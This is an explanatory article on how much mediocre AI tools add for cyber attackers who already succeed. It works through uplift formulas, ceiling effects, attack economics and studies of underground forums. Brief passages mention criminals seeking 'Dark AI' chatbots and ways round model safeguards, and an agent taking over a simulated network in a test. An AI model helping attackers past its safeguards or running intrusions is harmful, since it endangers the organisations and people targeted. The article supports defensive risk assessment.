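# How much low-quality AI tools add for cyber attackers who already succeed without them

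## What marginal uplift is and how it is counted

In research on AI and cybercrime, marginal uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with an AI tool and what the same attacker would achieve without it. The idea is hardest to apply to attackers who already do well. Many of them break in with stolen passwords, rent software from other criminals or run scripts that have circulated for years, none of which requires AI. Some have added AI tools since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and these tools often make mistakes. An attacker who already succeeds in most attempts has little room to succeed more often, so it is not obvious how a mediocre tool could matter to them.

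A tool that barely changes the odds that a single attack succeeds can still change how many attacks the same person carries out in a month. A study that measures only the odds will miss this effect.

### The comparison behind the word

Marginal uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with a tool and what they could do without it. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for judging the risk of replacing one system with another, similarly defines marginal risk as the risk under the new system minus the risk under the existing one, the baseline. An attacker's baseline includes every other tool and service they could use instead, such as other AI models. A chatbot that drafts a passable phishing email therefore may add nothing for an attacker who can already get a template for free, even if it helps a lot compared with writing from scratch.

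The baseline should also include ordinary automation. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign of business email compromise, in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier. The campaign reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Bulk-mailing software could work at that speed long before language models existed, so reach alone is not evidence of uplift from AI.

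Marginal uplift can also be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies improvement, although a treatment effect can go in either direction. The paper also found that leading organisations use the word in incompatible ways. The research institute RAND uses it for any rise in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between one version of a model and the next.

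AI developers also set safety thresholds in terms of uplift. One threshold quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is whether a model gives "material uplift", beyond other public research and tools, that would let a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The review criticizes the developer for not specifying how much uplift is material. An established criminal who logs in with a bought password also needs no new vulnerability, so a tool could help that person carry out many more attacks without coming close to the threshold.

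### Established attackers and low-quality tools

An established attacker is one who already succeeds regularly without AI. A novice is someone with little or no technical background in computer security. An attacker can be both, because regular success in cybercrime takes less technical skill than one might expect.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how cybercrime became a service industry. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools. Later, a market developed for tools that buyers found hard to use, followed by a market for help with configuring and running them. Sellers then found it more profitable to bundle the tools with the help and charge for access. This is cybercrime-as-a-service, in which criminals rent or buy ready-made tools, access and support from specialists. Some groups specialise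 in breaking into computer systems, and others rent out botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. Low-paid staff with almost no technical skill can do parts of the work. A person can therefore run a steady criminal business without knowing how to program, and an AI tool offered to that person has to compete with the suppliers they already use.

A low-quality AI tool is one whose output, compared with that of the best tools available at the time, is often wrong or mediocre and needs human correction. It may be a chatbot, which only answers questions, or an AI agent, which runs commands and carries out a series of steps on its own.

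Evidence that weak tools added nothing in one year does not necessarily apply to the weak tools of the next. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, in May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 solved about 60% by late 2025, according to figures collected in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). A tool that is much weaker than its rivals in 2026 may still outperform anything an attacker could get two years earlier.

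### Where a gain can arise

The harm that a group of attackers causes over a fixed period, such as a year, breaks down into four factors:

**expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success**

Murray and colleagues build their risk models on these same factors and express the result as expected annual damage in dollars. A tool can act on any of them:

- Success uplift is the change in the share of attempts that succeed.
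- Throughput uplift is the change in how many attempts an attacker can make in a given time or for a given cost.
- The number of attackers rises if the tool brings in people who would otherwise not have attacked anyone.
- The loss per success rises if the tool helps an attacker find richer victims or take more from each.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) also discusses throughput uplift, but its "capability uplift" includes both better skills and more people being able to launch sophisticated attacks.

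The formula holds by definition when each term is an average over the same set of attacks, but it doesn't show whether any tool changes any term. Averages can also mislead when the group of attackers changes. Suppose 100 established attackers make 10 attempts each and succeed in 80% of them, for 800 successes. A tool then draws in 100 newcomers, who make 10 attempts each and succeed in 10%. The average success rate drops from 80% to 45%, even though nobody has become worse and total successes have risen to 900. It is safer to calculate the product separately for each kind of attacker and add the results.

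The number of attacks on a population of targets is the number of attackers multiplied by the average number of attempts per attacker. The threat level combines this number with the severity of the attacks, so it can rise even if each attack stays as crude as before.

### The ceiling effect

An attacker might make 10 attempts a month, of which 8 succeed. If a tool raises the success rate from 80% to 82% and cuts the time per attempt by a fifth, the attacker can make 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 attempts a month. Of these, 82%, or 10.25, succeed, which is 28% more than before, though a test that measured only success rates would show a gain of two percentage points.

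These numbers are an illustration and do not come from any study. Varying them shows where the gain comes from.

| Illustrative case | Attempts a month | Success rate | Successes a month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 80% | 8 | – |
| Better success rate only | 10 | 82% | 8.2 | +2.5% |
| Faster attempts only | 12.5 | 80% | 10 | +25% |
| Both | 12.5 | 82% | 10.25 | +28% |
| Every attempt succeeds, no time saved | 10 | 100% | 10 | +25% |
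| Faster attempts, worse success rate | 12.5 | 70% | 8.75 | +9% |

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so there is a limit to how much any tool can raise it, called the ceiling effect. Even a flawless tool would add only a quarter to this attacker's monthly total if it saved no time. A tool that saves a fifth of the time adds the same quarter with no improvement in quality. A beginner who succeeds once in 50 attempts has room for a fiftyfold improvement, so a success-rate test can show a much larger gain for the beginner than for the established attacker.

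In the last row of the table, a low-quality tool makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but the attacker still has more successes in total because they make a quarter more attempts. The success rate would have to fall below 64% before the attacker had fewer successes than without the tool.

All this assumes that the attacker's own time limits the number of attempts, that the attacker spends the saved hours on more of them, and that enough equally easy targets remain. Any estimate must also subtract the time spent correcting the tool's output. If a tool produces a script in two minutes and its user needs an hour to repair it, the user may well complete fewer attempts than before. Extra attempts can also add risk, since each one gives defenders or the police another chance to notice something.

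A gain can be stated as a percentage or as a number of victims. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The attacker in the example gains 28%, which is 27 more successful attacks a year. A novice who goes from one successful attack a year to three gains 200%, which is two more attacks. Percentages make the novice's gain look larger, though the attacker who was already skilled adds most of the harm in this comparison.

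The scoring method can also create a ceiling. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of training people to work with AI, found no significant effect on one of its tasks. The paper describes this result as hard to interpret because the scoring scheme could not tell most participants apart. The AI model that graded the work gave an average score of 17.3, compared with 11.8 from human raters, which pushed more participants to the top of the scale. A hacking exercise that nearly every experienced participant completes would have the same problem. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at RAND that avoided part of this problem by recording completion and speed separately.

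### The attack chain and its bottleneck

Saving time leads to more completed attacks only if the attacker saves it at the right stage of the attack chain, the sequence from choosing a target to profiting from the attack. Rodriguez and colleagues use a well-known seven-stage version that starts with reconnaissance and ends with the attacker achieving their goal, which for a thief is getting usable money.

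The bottleneck is the stage that limits how many attacks an attacker can complete. If a gang can move the proceeds of only ten thefts a month, a tool that doubles its break-ins leaves it with a backlog. For many criminal businesses, the bottleneck is non-technical. Hughes and colleagues name the "boring" logistical work of administration, cashing out and managing customers as a key barrier to growth. An AI model that writes poor malware but competent customer-service messages could therefore help such a business more than one would expect from the model's score on a hacking test.

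Through cybercrime-as-a-service, an attacker can often pay a specialist to get past a bottleneck. Where that is possible, the gain from an AI tool at that stage is how much cheaper, faster or more reliable it is than the specialist, which may be very little.

### Three views of weak tools

Researchers disagree about how much weak AI tools help attackers in practice, and one view is that they change little. Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that low-skill users get little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, while skilled users mostly use AI to replace older habits such as pasting code and looking up syntax. They also report real adoption in bot farming and in writing approach emails, but they see existing business models growing in scale, with little sign of new ones.

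Others hold that small savings add up. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that human labour limits the number of attacks and that vulnerable targets are plentiful. If they are right, reducing the labour each attack takes will lead to more attacks, and the additional ones will hit poorly defended organisations that were not previously worth the effort. Murphy and Stone discuss advancing AI, not mediocre tools in particular, but their argument applies to any tool that saves attackers labour, and a flawed tool can do that.

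A third position is that weak tools hold attackers back. Coker (2026) reports in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* that Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, told a conference that AI had made attacks less effective in many cases. Larson described malware that does not run and phishing emails with empty bodies. Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026) likewise calls the reality "much sloppier" than the warnings suggested.

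These positions conflict less than they appear to, because each rests mainly on a different factor in the formula. Larson's examples concern the chance of success, and Larson accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale. Murphy and Stone focus on the number of attempts, and Hughes and colleagues mainly on who can take part and how the business is organised. Larson could be right that the quality of attacks is falling while the total harm still rises, as in the last row of the table.

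Researchers disagree mainly about evidence and method. Controlled trials mostly measure whether people complete set tasks, so they are better suited to questions about novices than to questions about throughput. Evidence from real attacks comes largely from telemetry, the records that security products collect from the computers and networks they protect. Clumsy use of AI is easier to recognise in these records than competent use. Whether small gains per attack add up depends on which step limits attackers and how they use the time they save, and both are hard to observe from outside.

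The choice of baseline is also in dispute. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several that AI companies use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and a competitor's current model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not specify consistently whether their baseline includes existing AI. The choice can determine how much uplift a tool appears to provide. One more mediocre tool adds almost nothing to a world that already has capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside their developer's monitoring, but the same tool may add a good deal if the baseline is a world without modern AI.

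## The case that weak AI tools change little

Most cybercriminals who lack a skill buy it or copy it from someone else. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, point out that for a few pounds anyone can rent an attack that floods a website with traffic. A chatbot that helps someone build a mediocre version of the same attack saves them a few pounds. Researchers who expect little from weak AI tools apply this reasoning to nearly all the technical work in cybercrime. They think a lack of skill wasn't holding most criminals back, so a cheap and unreliable new source of it makes little difference.

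### Skill was already cheap

In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire set up a fake copy of a gift-voucher website and took £6,000 in a week. Police found that his 197 PayPal accounts had received £323,000. The police told the press it was "a sophisticated cyber fraud", and the judge agreed, but Collier and Clayton call it run-of-the-mill. They argue that almost everyone involved in such a case has a reason to exaggerate the attacker's skill, since it makes the victim look less negligent and helps security companies sell more products.

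The paper sorts the people in and around cybercrime by technical skill. The few who discover new kinds of attack rank highest, and they are mostly academics, security professionals and state agencies. Below them are skilled intruders, who exploit known weaknesses, and tool builders, who package those weaknesses for sale. The tool builders' customers, whom the paper calls entrepreneurs, cause the vast majority of direct, serious harm and often know little about the technology. Among them, "technical ingenuity and skill are rarely the determinants of success", and what matters is the ability to run a small business.

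Division of labour is far advanced in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller of a ransomware service provides the malicious program, a dashboard for tracking its progress and storage for stolen files. The buyer has to deliver the program, set the ransom, collect it and launder the money. An AI model that writes malware gives this buyer another way to get a program they already have, and it doesn't help them launder the money.

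The argument is weaker where attackers cannot buy a substitute for the AI tool. Van Wegberg (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, tracked eight anonymous online marketplaces over six years and found the trade in criminal services "more spotty" than earlier research had assumed. Sales did not grow strongly, which suggested that criminals still had trouble outsourcing critical parts of their work. The data are old, but the point holds for any stage of an attack that specialists serve badly, because even a mediocre tool may have no cheap alternative there.

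### Six stages of a criminal innovation

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as founders of start-ups. Hughes, Collier and Thomas, whose study of underground forums is the main evidence for this view, use the model to ask where AI could make a difference. It has six stages:

1. Preconditions make the new crime possible.
2. Newcomers overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill or of particular resources.
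3. Those who get in compete to find a way of scaling up.
4. Bottlenecks slow their growth.
5. The crime keeps growing if defenders are absent or ineffective.
6. Saturation sets a limit, as competitors use up the available victims or resources.

A coding assistant acts mostly on the second stage, where cheap services had already lowered the barrier. If the constraint is a bottleneck such as cashing out, easier entry just means more people waiting at it. In an already saturated crime, the same income is split among more people. On this model, AI should help most in businesses that depend on volume and still need a lot of routine human work.

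The model also suggests that any change will be slow. Criminals cannot raise outside investment, so they have to pay for experiments out of their profits. A summary of the model on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". The lack of investment explains why criminals would pass over a tool that often fails, but it also means that one would expect a few quiet years even if the tools will eventually matter a great deal.

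### How the forum study worked

Hughes and colleagues first published their study in March 2026 and later extended it with data up to 10 July. They used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of 100 million posts from underground and dark-web forums, covering more than 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI model), kept every thread with a match, and then narrowed the set.

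| Step | Threads |
|---|---|
| Keyword matches up to 10 December 2025 | 808,526 |
| Of these, threads begun since 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release | 97,895 |
| Random sample across forums and dates | 300 |
| Random sample across topics that a statistical model had identified | 300 |
| Threads that a language model had labelled as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking | 2,603 |
| Total for close analysis by two researchers | 3,203 |

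One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours on the sites themselves.

The language model selected about four fifths of the closely analysed threads. Roughly 20% of the threads it picked were irrelevant, and its finer labels were almost always wrong, so the researchers dropped those labels. They also found that its selection alone gave a "wholly misleading" picture, because it was overwhelmingly about AI-assisted coding, while the random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common. This bias should have made AI-assisted coding look more important than it was, so it cannot explain why the study found so little benefit from it.

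The statistical model had a different weakness. When the researchers checked it against six boards devoted to AI, it had failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic. Its monthly counts, which never exceeded 100 threads for any of its 11 AI-related topics, therefore understate interest in AI.

### What the forums show about novices and skilled users

Beginners were very interested in "Dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safety restrictions or retrained for crime. Most threads about these products were requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. When people who said they had developed one much-publicised product withdrew it, they admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Many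 newcomers also wanted the company of other hackers, which a chatbot could not give them.

Safeguards on the mainstream models seem to have contributed. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. This explanation is separate from the fact that skill is cheap, and it may not hold for as long. If safeguards help keep novices from benefiting, capable models without them would remove that obstacle. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the cyber capabilities of the leading companies' models.

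People who could already program got more out of the tools. They broke jobs into small steps and corrected the mistakes they recognised, and several reported real time savings. One had spent an hour on ten free scripts for handling email, none of which did what was needed, before ChatGPT produced a working one at the first attempt. Most of the success stories, however, came from people's legitimate jobs and hobbies. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with an AI component. Skilled users also lost some of the saved time to checking and editing.

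### Fraud, bots and crowded markets

People on these forums used language models mainly for get-rich-quick schemes and petty fraud. They had the models write e-books or fill websites with articles to earn advertising money, often making no more than a few hundred dollars a week. Such schemes earn so little per item that they already depended on automation.

Website operators and romance scammers also ran into saturation. The operators complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and generated still more pages to make up for the lower income from each. Some romance scammers used AI to talk to more victims at once, while others used it to make a few conversations more convincing. Forum members said potential victims had grown suspicious of automated messages and that some now preferred to talk to chatbots openly, which made a real human correspondent more valuable. One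 participant guessed that if 5,000 people copied a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

Bot farming is the clearest success in the study. People who run large numbers of fake accounts had long tried to make them look human, and AI-generated content helped them hide the patterns that platforms look for. In a May 2026 statement on the research, the University of Edinburgh listed hiding these patterns among the most successful uses of AI, along with running social media bots for fraud and misogynistic harassment. All of this still took considerable human work.

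The extended data show much wider adoption. By July 2026 the keyword search had found 175,290 threads since November 2022, 79% more than seven months earlier. From January, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for ordinary programming, as legitimate software companies were doing. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a project, then found they could not make money from it. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding help as a new baseline that everyone shares, with no jump in profits.

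That finding warrants some caution because it rests on 575 threads, 548 of which came from the language-model selection that had proved so skewed in the first round. Criminals' profits are also a poor measure of harm to victims. If every spammer can send twice as many messages, competition may leave each of them no richer, but the public still receives twice as many.

### Vibercrime and the Stand-Alone Complex

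The researchers set out two scenarios to judge how much had changed. In the minimal one, "vibercrime", skilled criminals become somewhat more productive but have to spend time checking what the AI wrote. Beginners put out a glut of poor products they do not understand and cannot maintain. The main business models do not change.

In the most extreme scenario, called the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents do so much of the work that one person can buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and run an operation that used to take a chain of specialists. Some human labour would still be needed, because improvised systems break and defenders adapt. Operators would also compete for the same hijacked machines, servers and customers.

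Hughes and colleagues see traces of both, though duller than the names suggest, and they think even "Vibercrime" may overstate the disruption so far. Even in their minimal scenario, AI tools could have some effect, since a single programmer could maintain far more projects than before and work for several criminal groups at once. This throughput uplift could add to total harm without changing how the industry is organised.

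### Hutchins on the path of least resistance

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, reaches a similar conclusion from studying attackers' own systems. In MalwareTech's September 2026 essay *Machine Speed is a lie*, he writes that most attackers want something good enough, cheap and easy to maintain, and have no interest in the cutting edge. They usually pay for a service, and can rent malware, spam, phishing, access to company networks and even developers. Hutchins argues that AI output tends towards the average, while the better commercial services are well above it, and that renting them costs less than maintaining a home-made AI version. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), published by Hutchins's employer, the security company Expel, similarly concludes that low-skill attackers who use AI get low-quality results.

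Fast attacks are not new either. In 1988, the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. Ransomware gangs still carry out the middle part of an intrusion largely by hand, but Hutchins thinks that an ordinary script could do it on most networks and that gangs haven't automated it because they already succeed often enough. He accepts that intrusions are getting faster, but the trend began before ChatGPT, so its continuation does not show that AI is responsible.

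Hutchins also compares costs. The UK's AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network that was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins puts the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, or about $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and says an attacker could easily hire several people for that. The comparison is already dated, because later agents are cheaper and more capable. It also concerns an expensive attempt to automate a whole intrusion, so it is of little use for judging a cheap chatbot that saves someone an hour.

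The weakest step in Hutchins's argument is his explanation of why gangs have not automated more. If they have held off because automation takes more time and money than it is worth to them, a coding assistant that reduces both removes part of the reason. The assistant would not have to be very good, since Hutchins himself says the script is simple. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Collier and Clayton write that few of the people who run criminal infrastructure can automate even routine tasks, and that those who can gain a huge advantage over their rivals.

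### What open forums can miss

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, not invitation-only groups, and Hughes and colleagues exclude organised crime groups and state hackers. Lusthaus (2025) describes some organised groups as cybercriminal firms, including DarkSide and REvil, which carried out the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya respectively. Such a firm has managers and money, so it may be able to adopt a tool that is too difficult for a lone beginner, and it has no reason to discuss this in public. Even a busy open forum may have little to do with serious attacks. In *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) note that it is unclear whether all underground marketplaces matter equally.

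Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and that 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. Many people therefore try to use AI this way, but the figure doesn't measure whether they did better than they would have with a rented tool.

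Hughes and colleagues respond to the objection that successful users keep quiet. They argue that useful methods in these communities normally become products, so real gains should have produced a trade in AI tools and guides. They found almost none. Since then, such a trade has begun to appear. Axios reported in July 2026 that underground marketplaces were selling modified models and AI-powered hacking services. In October, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) described research by the security company Bitsight that found an autonomous hacking tool on sale on criminal forums and a 67% rise in talk about AI agents. Advertisements don't prove that a product works, and the Dark AI chatbots were widely advertised too. But Hughes and colleagues can no longer cite the absence of a market as evidence for their view.

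AI could also increase cybercrime by adding to the number of attackers, even if its tools helped none of them. From mid-2025, forum members worried about losing programming work to AI. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found similar fears when it analyzed underground forums. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs may push skilled developers into fraud and cybercrime, and that this could be the most important effect.

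The forum study is the best evidence for this view, but it also raises the most serious difficulty for it. It found gains in approach emails, conversations with victims, bot farming and server administration, much of which is the "boring" work that limits the size of many criminal businesses. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly describes AI's main contribution to cyberattacks as efficiency in operations attackers were already conducting. The case for little change is therefore strongest for malware and other technical work, where good substitutes are cheap, and much weaker for the routine labour that limits how many victims an established attacker can handle.

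## The case that small savings add up

An attacker with more potential victims than time to attack them can spend every hour a tool saves on more attacks, even if the attacks get no better. The argument holds only if the remaining targets are worth attacking and have been safe because the attacker lacked time.

### Trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone object to the usual debate over whether AI will favour attackers or defenders, because it assumes that defenders will spend more as the threat grows. That is true of what they call leading-edge organisations, such as Google, which take the risk seriously and can change their systems quickly. Most companies are what they call "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, understaff security and install updates late. The paper cites UK government figures from 2025 showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security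 updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any cyber security training in the past year.

Such neglect can be rational. A company that expects no attack, or only one that would cost it little, has little reason to pay for protection, and Murphy and Stone think this expectation was broadly right before AI. People had to do the work at most stages of an attack, and few had the training. Well-paid software jobs drew some of those who did away from crime, and others were afraid of arrest. Most firms escaped attackers' notice, and after a year without a damaging attack they had no reason to raise the next year's security budget.

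The main case study is Equifax, the US credit agency from which Chinese state hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans in 2017. Equifax learned of the flaw in March and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. The attack began in May, and the company took 76 days to notice. Years earlier, its own audit had found eight deficiencies in its patching. The case shows that a well-known company can have poor defences without outsiders realising. It is a weaker example of a firm once too small to be worth attacking, since records on 148 million people would have justified a lot of effort.

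Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken each of the old restraints on attackers. Attackers will hand parts of the work to AI, people without training will be able to join in, and investigators will find fewer of the human habits that now give culprits away. As the cost of an attack falls, more firms become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone also predict that attackers will exploit newly announced flaws sooner, which is worst for firms that update slowly.

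Much of this argument assumes that models will keep improving and that criminals can get around their safeguards. If a tool needs constant correction, its only benefit to them is the labour it saves.

The evidence that labour is what limits attackers is indirect. Murphy and Stone point out that the ransomware group Conti advertised jobs with demanding requirements, and infer that more staff would have meant more attacks. They also cite RAND research in which turning a software flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. Both pieces of evidence make it plausible that skilled labour was scarce, but they don't show how many extra attacks an hour saved on routine work would produce.

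### The counterarguments they consider

AI helps defenders too, and Murphy and Stone expect it to eventually give them a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on their networks. AI review should also make new code safer. But Murphy and Stone doubt that trailing-edge firms will benefit soon. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that vendors fixed 96.9% of the flaws it found before its deadline for publishing them. The main delay comes after the fix is released, because customers do not install it. AI monitoring also has to fit each company's mix of systems, which takes money and staff that trailing-edge firms have not been willing to provide.

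A firm might still wait to spend on security until attackers have found it. According to the paper, however, security specialists are already in short supply and would be harder to hire during a wave of attacks. Repairs can also take years. Customers bear much of the damage from a breach, which gives governments a reason to act but gives the firm little incentive to do so.

Attackers may also already be holding back on purpose to avoid provoking governments, in which case cheaper attacks would not necessarily lead to more of them. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to coordinate among more attackers, and that attackers cannot predict how much damage they will do. The group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack said it had not meant to cause widespread disruption. But the argument about numbers assumes that AI brings in new attackers, and the forum research found little sign that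 AI was turning beginners into capable ones.

### Why careless people mostly escape

The economics behind this argument predate ChatGPT. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why so many people ignore security advice and come to no harm. In one survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet an estimated fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

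They answer that a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average across everyone attacked. About a fifth of people in the survey had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. A thief who knew the name of one customer's dog might get into that customer's account. But finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, because it would be useless in nearly every case. The attack is therefore unprofitable, which also protects the few customers who would have fallen for it.

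The cost of attacks therefore protects people whose defences are poor. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) calls this cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". He calculates that even if there were two million cybercriminals, two billion internet users would outnumber them 1,000 to 1, so most people cannot have a determined attacker of their own.

Herley divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. Sending a bulk email to twice as many people costs hardly any more, whereas researching and writing to twice as many people individually costs about twice as much. The individual approach may succeed far more often, but the labour limits how many people an attacker can target. A language model could matter here even if it writes no better than a person, because it takes over some of the work needed for each target. Bulk email involves much less of this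 work, so a model would save much less there.

### When an attack pays

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, sets out the calculation. Suppose that a fraction *d* of the population is viable, meaning that an attack on them makes a net profit *G*. An attack on anyone else loses its cost, *C*. Attacking everyone pays if

**d × G > (1 − d) × C, or equivalently d > C ÷ (G + C)**

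If 1% of people are viable, an attacker breaks even when each success brings a net profit of 99 times the cost of an attempt. *G* + *C* is what the attacker takes from a victim before costs, so the break-even density is the cost of an attempt divided by the takings. Cutting the cost by 20% lowers the break-even density from 1% to 0.8%. It then becomes profitable to attack a population in which 0.9% of people are viable. A small saving can therefore expose one group of people all at once while having no effect on another.

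Herley also models attackers who choose their targets, as attackers usually do. In one example, 1% of people are viable targets, and the attacker earns nine times the cost of an attempt from each. Given one viable and one non-viable person at random, the attacker can tell which is viable 90% of the time. The attacker then profits most by attacking only 1.6% of the population, which leaves about two-thirds of the viable targets alone. Herley does not calculate the effect of making attempts 20% cheaper, but the same formulas give about a third more attacks and about 15% more victims. Victims increase more slowly than attacks because the additional targets are less likely to be viable.

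Cheaper attempts also help a small operator survive a run of failures. An attacker with $10,000 who pays $20 per attempt and succeeds, on average, once in a thousand attempts has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At $16 per attempt, the chance is about 54%.

These models also expose a gap in Murphy and Stone's case. Their survey figures show that many firms are poorly defended, but attacking a poorly defended firm is not necessarily profitable. The attacker still has to find the firm, get in and turn the access into money, all for less than the attack brings in. The argument needs a surplus of organisations worth attacking, and there are probably far fewer of those than vulnerable ones.

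### Why a crude lure can be the better one

In the "Nigerian" scam, someone offers a stranger a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. On a website that collects these emails, 51% of them mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Mentioning Nigeria seems a poor choice, since many people associate the country with this fraud.

Herley argues that scammers benefit from being recognised as scammers. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, which is wasted if the other person becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd story puts sceptical people off at the start. A more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but the scammer would make less money overall. Herley infers this from the model and the wording of the emails, without any data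 on what scammers earn.

If Herley is right, a tool that only improves the first email could make this scam less profitable. A tool that handles some of the replies has the opposite effect, because it reduces the work of talking to people who will never pay. The scammer can then answer more doubtful prospects and no longer needs such an off-putting story. The tool's messages could be worse than the scammer's own and still be useful, as long as they lose few of the people who would have paid.

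### How many more targets become worthwhile

The effect of a lower cost depends on how many targets lie just below the old threshold. Suppose the number of targets worth more than *c* to an attacker is proportional to *c* to the power −*a*, where a target's worth is its expected return (what the attacker would take, multiplied by the chance of success). This formula describes a population with a few very valuable targets and many poor ones. With a higher *a*, the number of targets grows faster as *c* falls. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) gives some reason to model targets this way, arguing that attacks requiring individual effort only make sense if value is very concentrated, with most people worth little.

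A 20% fall in the cost of an attack multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by 0.8^(−*a*), an increase of 25% when *a* = 1 and 56% when *a* = 2.

| Fall in cost per attack | Extra targets, *a* = 0.5 | Extra targets, *a* = 1 | Extra targets, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 11% | 23% |
| 20% | 12% | 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 41% | 100% | 300% |

For example, if 1,000 organisations are worth attacking when each attack costs $1,000, cutting the cost to $800 raises the number to 1,250 with *a* = 1 or about 1,560 with *a* = 2. With *a* = 2, the original 1,000 are worth $2,000 each on average and the new ones about $890, so the total value of the organisations worth attacking rises by only 25%.

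Attackers also need enough hours to carry out the extra attacks. If labour is the only cost and *a* = 1, 25% more attacks at 80% of the hours each take the same total time as before. If *a* = 2, the 56% increase in attacks would take 25% more hours in total, so it would happen in full only if attackers worked longer or new ones joined them.

The illustration generously assumes that every target costs the same to attack, that attackers can tell which targets are worthwhile, and that defenders do not react. It also requires the power law to hold for the modest targets near the threshold, which is a stronger requirement than holding for the richest ones. The values of *a* are examples and are not based on measurements of cybercrime.

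The 20% saving also has to apply to the cost of the whole attack. A tool that saves 20% on a stage accounting for a quarter of the cost lowers the total by 5%, which adds 5% or 11% to the number of targets. Florêncio and Herley also point out that attackers compete. If a hundred of them get into the same account, they have to share whatever is in it, so attacks can increase more than victims' losses do.

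### What the UK's cyber security agency expects

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years by improving existing methods. It rated the expected gain for three types of attacker on a four-level scale, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

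| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
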